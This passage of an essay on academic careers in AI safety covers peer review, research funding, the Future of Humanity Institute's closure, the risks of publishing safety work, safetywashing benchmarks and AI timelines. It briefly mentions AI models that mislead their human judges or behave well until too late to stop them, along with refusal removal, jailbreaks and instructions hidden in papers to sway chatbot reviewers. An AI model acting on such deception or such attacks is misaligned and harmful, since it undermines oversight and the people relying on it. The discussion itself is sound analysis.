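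The main conclusion holds even if extinction is unlikely, so the complaint about probabilities mostly misses the point. Nobody has a practical method for alignment, so it is also unfair to expect one from two economists. The objection about irreversibility is better, because if people could regain control after surviving a takeover, the loss would be smaller and the planner would pay less to prevent it. The April 2026 version still treats a takeover as irreversible, on the grounds that AI's abilities would keep growing much faster than people's.

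Growiec blamed a preference for data, which in this field are out of date by the time anyone has analysed them. He also suspected that the idea of extinction frightens editors. That is a guess, and an editor could have rejected the paper because she thought the scenario too speculative.

The authors eventually got the paper published without having to hide its subject. Growiec now lists it as appearing in *Economic Modelling* in 2026, and its authors thank two anonymous reviewers and the editor for their suggestions.

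It is hard to generalise from this case. Leading economics journals reject more than nine in ten submissions, many of them without review, so several rejections are normal for an economist with an ambitious paper. Growiec doesn't say how often his more conventional papers were rejected. In a comment elsewhere, he says that small changes to the established literature are much easier to publish, though he fears that such work ends up "irrelevant or actively misleading". But he had already published a journal article on the subject, *Existential risk from transformative AI* (Growiec 2024), and a reader of his account had got about ten papers on very advanced AI through peer review after many rejections. Growiec also mentions that Chad Jones, a well-known economist at Stanford, had warned of extinction in a leading journal.

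So economists can publish on extinction risk, but it seems to take them more time and effort. A full professor can put up with eight rejections, but an assistant professor who faces a tenure review in three years might reasonably choose another topic.

### Rigour and freedom

Krueger answered a version of the incentive objection in 2022, about a year after he started at Cambridge. He agreed that the incentives were real, and thought it might be worth going along with them to some extent to get a faculty job. But safety topics were entering the top conferences, and he thought there was a good chance that working on them would be a sound career move within about five years. He also believed that researchers could publish unusual work if it was technically rigorous enough. He thought this rigour was worth the effort even apart from publication, because other machine learning researchers could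 build on the result and because it is much harder to tell whether you are making progress without it.

Gleave strongly agreed with him about rigour. People often told Gleave that they couldn't publish on some subject, but in his experience they were rarely right. They had to work harder to explain the idea and justify their claims, which he thought was good for them. But he also thought computer science was too dismissive of speculative and conceptual work, which is often wrong but is an invaluable source of ideas. Another participant saw this dismissiveness as a direct result of the demand for rigour. This drawback is easy to overlook because people can see the progress a rigorous field makes but not the ideas that were abandoned.

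Krueger and Gleave would probably have told the imaginary student to test the existing detectors more thoroughly and explain why their failures mattered. With a good enough argument, she might have published that without a new algorithm. Their advice helps less earlier, when someone is still trying to work out what the right question is and has nothing to be rigorous about.

A sympathetic supervisor can protect a student at that stage. Krueger said a doctoral student can have almost total freedom, depending on the supervisor. According to *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia and Coordination*, he had no research agenda of his own and tried to let his seven students pursue theirs. His own time as a student had been hard because the people around him did not understand or care about the risk. He advised new students to coordinate so that several ended up in the same place.

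Tenure gives a professor the freedom to work on unpopular questions, and some professors use it. In *Academic Research Does Not Exist To Serve Industry*, Raffel writes that he increasingly wants to work on the risks of modern AI, even when this goes against what companies want. But a tenured professor's students don't have tenure, and a five-year project that may produce nothing puts their careers at risk. A considerate supervisor may therefore steer students towards publishable work even when she no longer needs it herself.

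Outside money can help, but only if the funder chooses the work carefully. Byrnes thought that a donor who endowed a chair in AI safety would get very little, because the university would let its professors do what they would have done anyway and add "AGI safety" to its press releases. He thought donors should instead fund a particular project by a particular professor, which they could compare with projects elsewhere.

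### Papers, grants and posts since then

Krueger was right about the conferences, which now accept so many safety papers that students no longer harm their prospects just by working on the subject. But the growth includes every kind of safety work, and we can't tell from it how many authors asked the question they most wanted to answer.

Funding has also become easier to find, though much of it comes from a few sources. According to Transformer, US federal agencies have limited interest in alignment research. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 for work on very advanced AI, with universities among the recipients. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation awarded $10.9 million to 11 projects on safe AI, from a programme that Open Philanthropy helped to fund. In July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute launched a £15 million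 fund for alignment research. Poland's National Science Centre paid for Growiec's work under a grant with the word "Extinction" in its title, so at least one state funder was less wary of the subject than the journals were.

New funding also makes new research topics fashionable. Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe joked in 2024 that academics were taking up mechanistic interpretability because students needed advisers, funders needed people to give grants to, and there was free pizza. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the enthusiasm for the subject misguided. Whether or not interpretability deserves the enthusiasm, a researcher who chooses topics to suit a safety funder still has the problem Skade described, although the funder at least cares about the risk.

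There is much less evidence about faculty posts, and nobody seems to have counted how many universities hire people to work on catastrophic risk. Krueger moved from Cambridge to a professorship in Montreal, and Transformer reported that Saphra was about to become a professor at Boston University. These cases show that such careers are possible, but not how many good candidates failed to get a post. Houssard cites a finding that about 70% of new AI PhDs go straight to companies, so most students will never come up for tenure, though many still need conference papers to get a research job at a company.

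### What an accepted paper is worth in 2026

All this assumes that conferences can tell good papers from bad ones, which is becoming harder. NeurIPS received 9,122 submissions in 2021 and 21,575 in 2025, of which it accepted about a quarter. ICLR received about 11,600 for its 2025 conference and more than 19,000 for 2026. The number of experienced reviewers can't grow nearly as fast, so organisers have had to recruit students and require authors to review.

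Some reviewers have a chatbot write their reviews. Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting machine-written text, analysed the 75,800 reviews written for ICLR 2026 and classified 21% as entirely machine-written. Each paper had about four reviews, so if the machine-written ones had been assigned at random, about 60% of papers would have received at least one. The detector is not perfect, and Pangram benefits from publicity, but even half that rate would be high.

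AI-assisted reviews may also change which papers are accepted. In *The AI Review Lottery* (2024), Latona and colleagues estimated that at ICLR 2024 an AI-assisted review raised a borderline paper's chance of acceptance by about five percentage points. Reviewers also miss errors. In January 2026 GPTZero, another detection company, reported about 100 invented references in some 50 papers that NeurIPS had accepted.

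Conferences have started to punish this. ICML banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers to get a favourable review from a chatbot. For its 2026 conference, the organisers hid instructions of their own in the submissions, which would make a chatbot use certain phrases in its review. They caught about 500 reviewers who had agreed not to use a chatbot, and rejected 497 papers by those reviewers. This probably frightened many people, but the method only caught reviewers who pasted the whole file into a chatbot and didn't read the result carefully.

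Acceptance was a noisy signal even before submissions surged. In 2021 NeurIPS sent 882 submissions to two separate committees, and each committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted. With an acceptance rate of about a quarter, random decisions would have made that about three quarters, so the committees agreed much more than chance would predict but still disagreed often. NeurIPS does not seem to have published a repeat since, so the effect of more than twice as many submissions is unknown, though it is unlikely to be good.

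Noisy reviewing mostly delays a decent paper. A paper with a 50% chance of acceptance at each conference has an 87.5% chance of getting in within three submissions, and other researchers can read and judge the preprint in the meantime. But a hiring committee that trusts each acceptance less has a reason to want more of them, because luck matters less across ten papers than in one. Poor reviewing therefore adds to the pressure to publish often and makes the two-year project an even worse bet.

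### The closure of the Future of Humanity Institute

A university can close a research group even if it publishes good papers and has generous donors. Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005, and it became one of the first academic centres to study human extinction and the risks of advanced AI. He wrote *Superintelligence* (2014) there. In 2018 Open Philanthropy committed more than £10 million to the institute's work. Oxford closed the institute on 16 April 2024.

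In its closing statement, the institute blamed growing administrative obstacles in the Faculty of Philosophy, to which it belonged. From 2020, the faculty did not let it raise money or hire, and in late 2023 it decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. Anders Sandberg, a researcher there for most of its existence, wrote in a final report that bureaucracy had gradually suffocated it. Staff once had to read and write 308 emails to get a small grant into the institute's account, after both the funder and the university had approved it.

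The university gave a much shorter account. It said it had decided to close the institute after considering the best structures for its research, as it regularly did. It recognised the institute's contribution to an emerging field and expected researchers elsewhere in Oxford to continue the work. It did not explain the freeze. Some journalists linked the closure to a racist email that Bostrom wrote in the 1990s, which became public in January 2023 and for which he apologised. Its publication may have affected the decision to close the institute, but it can't have caused the freeze, which began more than two years earlier.

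Sandberg also thought the institute had put too little effort into its relations with the rest of the university, and that its staff had several times misjudged how colleagues would take their messages. The institute was an awkward fit for a philosophy faculty, since much of its work was on AI, biology and policy, and another faculty might have treated it better. It is hard to divide the blame without the faculty's version of events.

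FHI's donors could fund researchers, but only the university could employ them. A professor with her own grant is less vulnerable to the university's employment decisions than an institute of researchers on temporary contracts. She needs the administration to approve only a few students, and if she has tenure, the faculty can't remove her by letting a contract expire.

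## When publishing safety research does harm

Publishing safety research can make a catastrophe more likely. The research may help companies build more capable AI, or sell more of their current AI and spend the money on the next model. Either would leave less time to prepare for dangerous systems. Attackers may also learn something useful from a paper, such as where a model's safeguards are weak.

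Attackers can make use of published safety research quickly. Arditi and his colleagues showed how refusals work inside a model, and within weeks hobbyists had released models with the refusals removed. Security researchers usually tell a product's maker about a weakness privately, allow time for repairs (often about 90 days), and then publish. The Carnegie Mellon team that found ways to make chatbots ignore their safety training warned the main companies before publishing. Advance warning works when a company runs the model on its own computers. It does much less for open-weight models, because nobody can repair the copies that people have already downloaded. Delaying a paper that explains how to cause mass harm may not help either, because there may be no way to repair the weakness it describes.

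The effect on AI progress is harder to judge, since the same result often makes a model both safer and more useful.

### The argument over human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known example. In OpenAI's tests in 2022, people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Models trained with RLHF also gave about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful. Later that year OpenAI used RLHF to train ChatGPT, which by one estimate had 100 million monthly users within two months.

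Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He had never expected simple versions of RLHF to be enough, because people cannot easily judge the consequences of what a very capable system does, and such a system might behave well until it was too late to stop it. He wanted to work on remedies, such as having AI systems help the human judges. But most researchers he talked to thought that training on expensive human judgements was impractical, so they had no reason to care how it might fail until somebody made it work. The RLHF work also gave researchers realistic failures to study, such as models that mislead their judges.

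Christiano did not think RLHF had sped up AI by much. He thought companies could have done nearly as well by training models to imitate good example answers, and that they would have adopted RLHF sooner or later. He made what he called a wild guess that his work at OpenAI had accelerated AI progress by a few tenths of a percent over those years; three tenths of a percent of four years is a little over four days.

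Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought this was far too low. He wrote in the comments that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3, and that ChatGPT's success was worth roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved, and that ChatGPT was free, easy to use and aimed at the public. Habryka then pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved so badly at its launch in February 2023 that he called it economically unviable. He believed that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, but he was relying on another user's guess.

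Habryka's and Christiano's estimates were closer than they looked. Habryka put the extra investment at $10 billion out of a total AI investment of $200–500 billion, or 2–5%, and Christiano accepted that. Christiano guessed that dangerous AI would have come one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. Habryka thought the extra money would do more harm than the average dollar of AI investment because more of it would go directly towards human-level AI. He also saw a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

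Another reader objected that if RLHF was coming anyway, Christiano's work had done no good either. He answered that doing things sooner matters. That applies to both the benefit and the harm, so the comparison is between some extra years of experience with a basic safety method and perhaps a few weeks' less time overall.

Christiano also thought that losing a week in 2018 did little harm because so few people were working on safety. That is right if the field grows in response to AI progress, as it did after ChatGPT. If it grows at its own pace, for example because students take years to train, the week is lost at the end, when many more people would have been working on safety. Habryka was probably right that RLHF mattered commercially, since developers went on to train almost every major chatbot on people's preferences. But nobody has measured what they would have achieved without it, and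 whether the net effect was good or bad remains a matter of judgement.

### Safety scores that measure general ability

RLHF at least aimed at a safety problem, but some work called safety research may hardly differ from ordinary capability research. Publishing it could speed up AI while making people feel safer. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) looked for this problem in benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. If a safety benchmark mainly measures general ability, a company can raise its score by training a bigger model and advertise that as progress on safety.

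The team took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and medical questions, and put the tests on a common scale. They then found the weighted sum of the 12 scores on which the models differed most, known in statistics as the first principal component. It captured about 71% of the variation, and each model's value on it was its capabilities score. Next they ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, with a higher score always meaning safer, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, Spearman's rank correlation (without ties) is:

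ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose four models are ranked twice, and the two rankings differ only in the order of the last two. The squared rank differences sum to 2, so ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8, or 80%. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and the team counted anything under 40% as low.

| Benchmark | What a good score is meant to show | Correlation with capability |
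|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts (used in research on supervising AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| GCG | Resisting computer-generated text that bypasses safety training | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |
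| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks closely tracked models' general capability. The team blamed this partly on how researchers and companies win approval. Work by a well-known safety researcher counts as safety work almost automatically, companies want to look responsible, and applicants describe ordinary projects as safety to please a funder. The team advised working on problems that bigger models will not solve. This is especially good advice for universities, because companies will build the bigger models anyway.

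Ren and his co-authors considered the weapons benchmark hard to abuse because more capable models do worse on it. But its negative correlation with capability is about as strong as QuALITY's positive one, and a model that knew nothing would do very well on it. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes a similar point about GPT-5, which one might call less safe than GPT-2 because GPT-2 was never able to help anyone design a weapon.

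### What critics and later studies found

Khoja, Ren and colleagues (2024) summarised the study on LessWrong in *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*. A reader there complained that the paper relied on the "slope" of the relationship, as well as the correlation, without defining the slope in its methods. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't change the correlations.

A more serious difficulty is that comparing models does not show what a safety method does to any one of them. Scores on a test can rise with ability across 26 models, and the test can still show whether a particular kind of training made one of them more honest. The team knew this, but answered that researchers tend to stop controlling for ability once a benchmark becomes popular, as had happened in earlier work on image recognition. Their conclusion that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide to research goes beyond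 their evidence. The figure for MT-Bench shows that it is a poor test of alignment, and a theorist worried about deception by very capable systems would already have said so.

The weaker correlations may also be accidental. With 26 independent models, chance would produce a correlation beyond 0.39 in either direction about one time in twenty, and models from the same company are not really independent. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes how easily a small sample can mislead. Two safety benchmarks for AI agents seemed to conflict on the first seven models, with a correlation of −0.64, but the correlation was +0.02 on 18 models.

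Wang's team also found that the link with capability can depend on how the same answers are scored. In R-Judge, a model reads records of what AI agents did and labels each one safe or unsafe. The benchmark's usual score, F1, had a correlation of 0.76 with a test of general knowledge, but the share of harmless records that a model labelled safe had a correlation of only 0.16. F1 gives no direct credit for recognising harmless records. A program that always answers "unsafe" would score 0.69, better than five of the 21 real models.

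In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Safety benchmarks that were supposed to measure the same thing often ranked the models quite differently, so a good score on one is weak evidence of a good score on another. Ren's team had warned in 2024 that part of BBQ, a test of social bias, mostly measures ability, and that Google DeepMind was nevertheless reporting that part as a safety result. The warning does not seem to have changed much, because two years later Desai's team found that accuracy on BBQ was closer to tests of reasoning than to other tests of bias, and that it was often the only bias result companies published.

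*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, finds that safety is only partly correlated with capability. It reports that training aimed at safety reduced agents' weaknesses by more than greater ability would explain. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes measuring misuse more directly, by how much more harm people can do with a model's help. This is closer to what matters for a catastrophe, but it is slower and more expensive to test than a list of questions.

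### MIRI's private research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) decided not to publish most of its work. In November 2018 its executive director, Nate Soares (2018), announced in *2018 Update* that MIRI would keep results internal unless staff decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety.

MIRI was trying to clear up basic confusions about what it means to aim an intelligent system at a goal. Soares could not tell in advance whether the answers would also help people build more powerful AI. He thought everyone should have results like interval arithmetic, which tracks rounding errors in a calculation and makes computers more reliable without making them faster. But if MIRI's ideas were more like probability theory, which turned out to be central to the discovery of modern machine learning, publishing them might do harm that nobody would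 notice for five or ten years.

Soares also gave reasons for secrecy that had nothing to do with danger. He thought half-formed ideas were of little use to outsiders, and that explaining them took time from research. He reported that people at MIRI avoided whole areas of thought when they expected to publish, and thought more freely in closed meetings. This is believable, but it is the researchers' own impression, and a group that had just chosen secrecy would probably find it helpful.

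He expected substantial drawbacks, including fewer chances to test possible recruits, less outside criticism, and more difficulty raising money. Raising money was less of a problem than he feared. In 2020 MIRI received $4.38 million from Open Philanthropy alone and spent a little over $7.4 million.

MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (December 2020) quoted Soares as saying that the research project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. Soares did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory behind it was wrong.

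The project might have failed in public too, so this doesn't show that secrecy was a mistake. But outsiders still can't tell which of his three explanations is right. They also had no chance to find flaws in the theory in 2018, and other groups couldn't learn what to avoid. The secrecy may have prevented no harm, since ideas that didn't work were unlikely to help anyone build powerful AI. MIRI has since lost confidence in alignment research more generally. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, its new head, Malo Bourgon, placed policy and communications ahead of research.

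Soares himself said that secrecy matters less when dangerous AI is close, because a deep new idea takes years to influence how companies build AI. If they are about to succeed with existing methods, the idea will arrive too late to speed them up. His argument for keeping basic theory private is therefore weaker in 2026 than it was in 2018. The delay in adopting new ideas doesn't apply to something like RLHF, which a company can use immediately.

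### The case for publishing

Publication lets outsiders find mistakes. Wang and the other four members of that team, all independent researchers, could discover the problem with R-Judge only because its creators had released the data and the scoring program.

Publishing also makes a safety method available to every developer. Sharing it only with three friendly companies does nothing to make a fourth safer, and any of them could cause a catastrophe. The developers a researcher doesn't know may well have the weakest safety teams.

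The likely harm from one ordinary paper is also tiny. Georgetown University estimates that about 2% of AI research is on safety. If those papers advance capability a tenth as much as other papers do, together they account for roughly 0.2% of progress, or less than a day's worth a year. Christiano makes a similar argument. This is a good reason not to worry about the typical paper, though the typical paper doesn't reduce the risk by much either. Rare cases like RLHF advance capability much more than the average, so an author who thinks her result could be another exception can't rely on this argument.

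### Deciding about one result

A researcher deciding whether to publish could first ask who would gain most from the result and what they would do with it. The safetywashing study mainly helps people who buy, fund or regulate AI see through misleading claims, and attackers learn nothing from it, so publishing it was an easy decision. A cheaper way to train chatbots mainly helps the companies that sell them. It is worth publishing for safety's sake only if using it would make those companies safer.

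Then she should estimate how soon somebody else would find the same thing. Suppose that publication would help defenders by B units a month and attackers or reckless developers by H, and that others would publish the result in T months anyway. The net effect of publishing now is:

T × (B − H)

Whether publishing is good or bad depends on the balance between B and H, and T determines how much it matters. For DPO, T was close to zero because Google had a similar method, so keeping DPO private would have achieved almost nothing.

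Finally, she should ask whether telling only the developers would work as well as publishing. If B is 10, H is 4 and T is 3, publishing is worth 18. If private sharing would keep 8 of the 10 units of benefit and allow only 1 unit of harm, it is worth 21, slightly more than publishing. But if the companies would act on only half of what she told them, the benefit falls to 4 and private sharing is worth 9. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep embarrassing findings quiet, so she should agree on a publication date with them before she shares anything.

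A university researcher has a personal incentive to publish even when publishing does harm, because a hiring committee gives her no credit for a result it can't read. A delay hurts her career much less than permanent secrecy. Conferences take about four months to reach a decision, so she can submit the paper, give developers 90 days to fix their models, and still post the preprint before the reviewers finish. The main risk to her is that another group will publish first, in which case her delay would have protected people only until then.

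## Training other researchers, and whether the benefit comes in time

A professor's students may do more to reduce the risk than her papers do. David Krueger made this his first argument for working at a university. In *AI x-risk reduction*, he estimated that a professor can produce about ten new researchers in five years, compared with about three for a researcher at a company. He called this a quick estimate and didn't show how he reached it.

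### Two generations of researchers

The gap widens quickly if the new researchers train others at the same rate. After five years, the professor and her ten students make 11 people. If each of them trains ten more over the next five years, there are 121, so she has added 120. The company researcher's group grows from 1 to 4 to 16 over the same ten years, so he has added 15. The professor has then added eight times as many researchers as he has, up from about three times as many after five years.

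This is far too optimistic, because new graduates can't usually supervise doctoral students. Suppose a student finishes her doctorate in five years, spends two years in a temporary post and then becomes a professor. Her first student will graduate about 12 years after she started, so universities won't produce a second generation within the ten years.

The number of students a professor can supervise may also be limited. After he started at Cambridge, Krueger learned of a rule limiting him to eight doctoral students at once, though he said there were ways around it. If a doctorate takes five years, a professor under that rule can produce at most eight graduates every five years, and fewer at first because a new group fills gradually. Krueger's estimate of ten may have included people the rule doesn't cover, such as master's students.

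Some graduates also stop working on the risk, for example by joining a team that makes models more capable. The second row of the table shows the result if half of all trainees stop this work, whoever trained them, and the graduates who continue go to companies and train people there at Krueger's company rate. The professor then adds eight of her own students over ten years, plus six people trained by her first four. The third row shows the result if everyone trained in a company keeps working on safety, which is possible because safety teams choose people for that work.

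| Assumptions | Added by the professor in ten years | Added by the company researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Krueger's rates, and everyone trains others at the same rate | 120 | 15 |
| Eight students per five years, half of all trainees leave, graduates train others in companies | 14 | 5 |
| The same, but nobody trained in a company leaves | 20 | 15 |

The professor is still ahead in every row, but her lead shrinks from 8:1 to between 3:1 and 4:3. All these figures include people who would have entered the field without her. If six of her eight students would have found another supervisor who cared about the risk, she has added two researchers and given the other six somewhat better training.

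Short training programmes have made the comparison even closer. MATS takes only a few months, and its mentors work in companies and nonprofits as well as universities. A company researcher who took two people in each of two rounds a year would help train 20 in five years, twice Krueger's figure for a professor. A few months of mentoring are worth much less than a doctorate, and some participants already have a doctorate or are partway through one. But researchers no longer need a professorship to train more than a few people. Krueger has used this route himself. He and his two co-authors on Field and colleagues' interview study of AI researchers all gave MATS as their affiliation.

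Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, disagreed with Krueger about what makes a field grow. He replied that a field grows more when somebody does good research that gives others something to work on, and that students can learn general research skills in any decent doctoral programme. He also thought that early research mattered more than later research, and that he did better and faster work in industry. DPO is a good example of growth through research, since many people who published extensions of it had presumably never met its inventors.

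Shah's argument works for people whose research starts a new area of study, and few papers do that. Krueger expected little from his own technical work, so it made sense for him to rely on other people. Another reader asked what this would mean for professors who study language models. If important work needs the largest models, these professors' whole impact might come from graduates who leave for companies. Krueger suggested working with companies or pressing governments for money, and said he was more optimistic than most about experiments on toy problems.

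### What a doctorate teaches

Most people who consider the academic route are deciding whether to start a doctorate, which is a much smaller commitment than becoming a professor. In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, Gleave, Ortega and McGowan recommend a doctorate to those who want to become research leads. A research lead thinks of new projects, picks the promising ones and decides what to do when the results come in.

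This kind of judgement takes a long time to learn alone. Testing an idea can easily take six months, but an experienced supervisor can often tell in one conversation that it won't work. So a student who proposes an idea every week gets weekly feedback on her judgement, instead of twice a year. She can also learn to predict what other good researchers in the department would say, and eventually to disagree with them for good reasons.

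Gleave, whose opinions make up most of the essay, thinks the alternatives usually teach this less well. A researcher working alone on a grant may get comments on a document only every three months, but most people need at least an hour with a mentor every other week. An engineer in a company learns to build experiments faster than a doctoral student, but usually tests other people's ideas. Still, he does not recommend a doctorate to most people in AI safety. He thinks future engineers should join a good engineering team, and that a doctorate has limited use for communications or management.

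He also thinks doctoral students become good at predicting whether a project will work, but not at judging whether its result would matter for safety, unless people around them care about that question. Many students also suffer from poor mental health, often with little support, and some waste their freedom on small projects that are likely to succeed.

80,000 Hours agrees that a doctorate is almost the default for research leads, and notes that the vast majority have one. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the people who get into good doctoral programmes might have become research leads anyway. The two recommendations are also not independent, because Gleave reviewed the 80,000 Hours guide before publication.

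Gleave and 80,000 Hours differ more on timing. Gleave thinks it takes about five years to become a research lead, so a doctorate looks unattractive if AI that transforms society is less than five years away. If it is ten years away, the graduate still has about five years to use her skills. 80,000 Hours says the choice doesn't depend much on how soon such AI arrives. It argues that differences in personal fit matter more than the delay, that people spend their first couple of years in any career learning the basics, and that a student can do useful research before she graduates. She can also leave if she learns that there is less time than she thought.

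The longer plan of becoming a professor is harder to defend. A reader asked Krueger whether a person just starting a doctorate would have to wait 10 to 15 years for academia to become clearly the best option, and he said yes. A bioengineering researcher who had advised at least ten people on doctorates thought professors could do almost nothing directly useful before tenure. By then, their chosen subject might no longer matter.

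The same critic suggested persuading existing faculty to work on safety, because students had sometimes changed what their supervisors worked on. A student could spend a year testing this before committing fifteen years. Safety papers from outside the known safety organisations have increased rapidly, which suggests that established academics do change subject, although nobody knows how many of them were persuaded by a student.

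### How much less later work is worth

Krueger thought a university would start to look clearly better than a company if AI was more than five to ten years away. To prefer industry, someone would therefore have to be quite confident that AI was closer than that. He also thought people had little chance of avoiding a catastrophe if AI came very soon, and that they should perhaps focus on scenarios in which they had more time and their work could make more difference.

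When he repeated this in 2022, a commenter replied that the argument supported the opposite conclusion. If AI comes late, far more people will have worked on safety by then, so each will matter less. The commenter guessed that work should count about ten times less for each decade of delay. This combined a 20-fold loss because the problem would be less neglected with a twofold gain because it would be more tractable.

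The first part depends on how much work it will take to make advanced AI safe, which nobody knows. Suppose the answer is as likely to lie between 1,000 and 2,000 researcher-years as between 10,000 and 20,000, and similarly for every other doubling within some range. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who works on preparing for advanced AI, has suggested this assumption for problems of unknown difficulty. An extra 100 researcher-years then covers a tenth of the first interval but only a hundredth of the second. If a and b are the least and the most work the problem could need, and E is the total work done, then:

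chance of success = log(E/a) / log(b/a)

value of one more unit of work = 1 / (E × log(b/a))

The value of an extra year's work is inversely proportional to the total amount of work done. If that total grows 20-fold with each additional decade, the value of an extra year's work falls to a twentieth with each one.

Tractability here means how much doubling the effort would raise the chance of success. Under the assumption above, tractability stays the same however much work people have already done. But the problem might be so hard that doubling five years of work would achieve almost nothing, while doubling fifteen years could be enough. The commenter allowed for this with a twofold gain per decade, a figure they did not derive, and this reduces the loss from 20 to 10. Another commenter, who had independently made the same objection to Krueger, would have guessed a factor of three to five.

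The lower estimate fits the headcounts better. McAleese's count of technical safety researchers doubled in about three years, and at that rate it would grow about tenfold in a decade. Dividing by two for tractability gives a factor of five. The number of conference papers has grown much faster, but many of them probably represent little work on catastrophic risk. The critic from bioengineering, who was generally hostile to academic careers, valued work now at only about twice as much as work 15 years away. A tenfold discount per decade would make work now about 32 times as valuable.

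The commenter accepted that very effective training could outweigh the discount. A professor who starts now could have eight graduates after about five years. If the value of a researcher's work falls by a factor of ten per decade, a five-year delay divides it by 3.2, so the eight are worth about 2.5 researchers today. If it falls by a factor of four, they are worth four. But someone who starts a doctorate now could not produce eight graduates until about year 12, when they would be worth half a researcher today at the higher discount, or one and a half at the lower one. The training argument is therefore much stronger for Krueger, who already had an offer from Cambridge, than for a student who hopes to follow him.

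### The years left after a doctorate

The AI Futures Project, led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts when the first automated coder will arrive, which it defines as the point when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. His colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026).

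In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about a more demanding milestone, artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defined AGI as AI that is better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the median forecast date was 2050.

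The table applies these dates to a student who starts a five-year doctorate in January 2027 and would otherwise work for 35 years after it. A median alone doesn't give an average, so the last two columns assume that the AI has the same chance of arriving in each year. If the median date is m years away and it takes D years to reach some stage of a career, the average time left after that stage is, ignoring retirement:

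(m / ln 2) × 2^(−D/m)

| Forecast | Median date | Years left after the doctorate if the median is exactly right | Average years left after the doctorate | Average years left after tenure in year 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, automated coder | Mid-2028 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Lifland, automated coder | Mid-2030 | 0 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| Expert panel, AGI if it comes before 2100 | 2050 | 18.5 | 19 | 13 |

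Including the 20% chance that the panel does not agree on AGI before 2100 raises the 19 years to about 22. The rows are about different events, so they do not contradict each other. AI could replace software engineers in 2028 and still take two more decades to outperform good lawyers, doctors and managers. Neither event would necessarily end useful safety research, and a catastrophe could come before either.

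Lifland's row shows why 80,000 Hours thinks uncertainty makes delay less harmful. If an automated coder arrives on his median date, the student will still be working on her doctorate, but there is a 37% chance that she finishes before it arrives, in some cases many years before. On average she has five years before it arrives, 3.2 of them during her doctorate. On such a forecast, her work as a student matters more than what she does afterwards, so a supervisor who lets her work on the risk immediately is worth more than a better-known one.

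AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts earlier since April, including a slight shift in August reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026). By then it had begun to use estimates of how much AI speeds up engineers inside AI companies. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, the gain is 0.5, and the method extrapolates how long that gain takes to double.

The larger change came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times). METR guessed that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, meaning roughly that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human team without AI. If they are right,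 a student who starts in January will still be in her first year when that happens. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors, but they thought it very unlikely that any would change the main conclusions.

Ramez Naam disputes such forecasts in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that they rely too much on benchmark tasks with a clear right answer. He says data from inside OpenAI and Google show that AI can complete only much shorter tasks in real research, and that OpenAI's figures grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. He had little or no comparable data from Anthropic, the company that METR studied. For now, a student would be unwise to choose a doctorate whose benefits come only after she graduates, or to turn down a good one because she is sure that human research will end in 2027.

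### AI systems that do research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that, by its own measurements, the company had an automated research intern, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, during the second year of the imagined doctorate.

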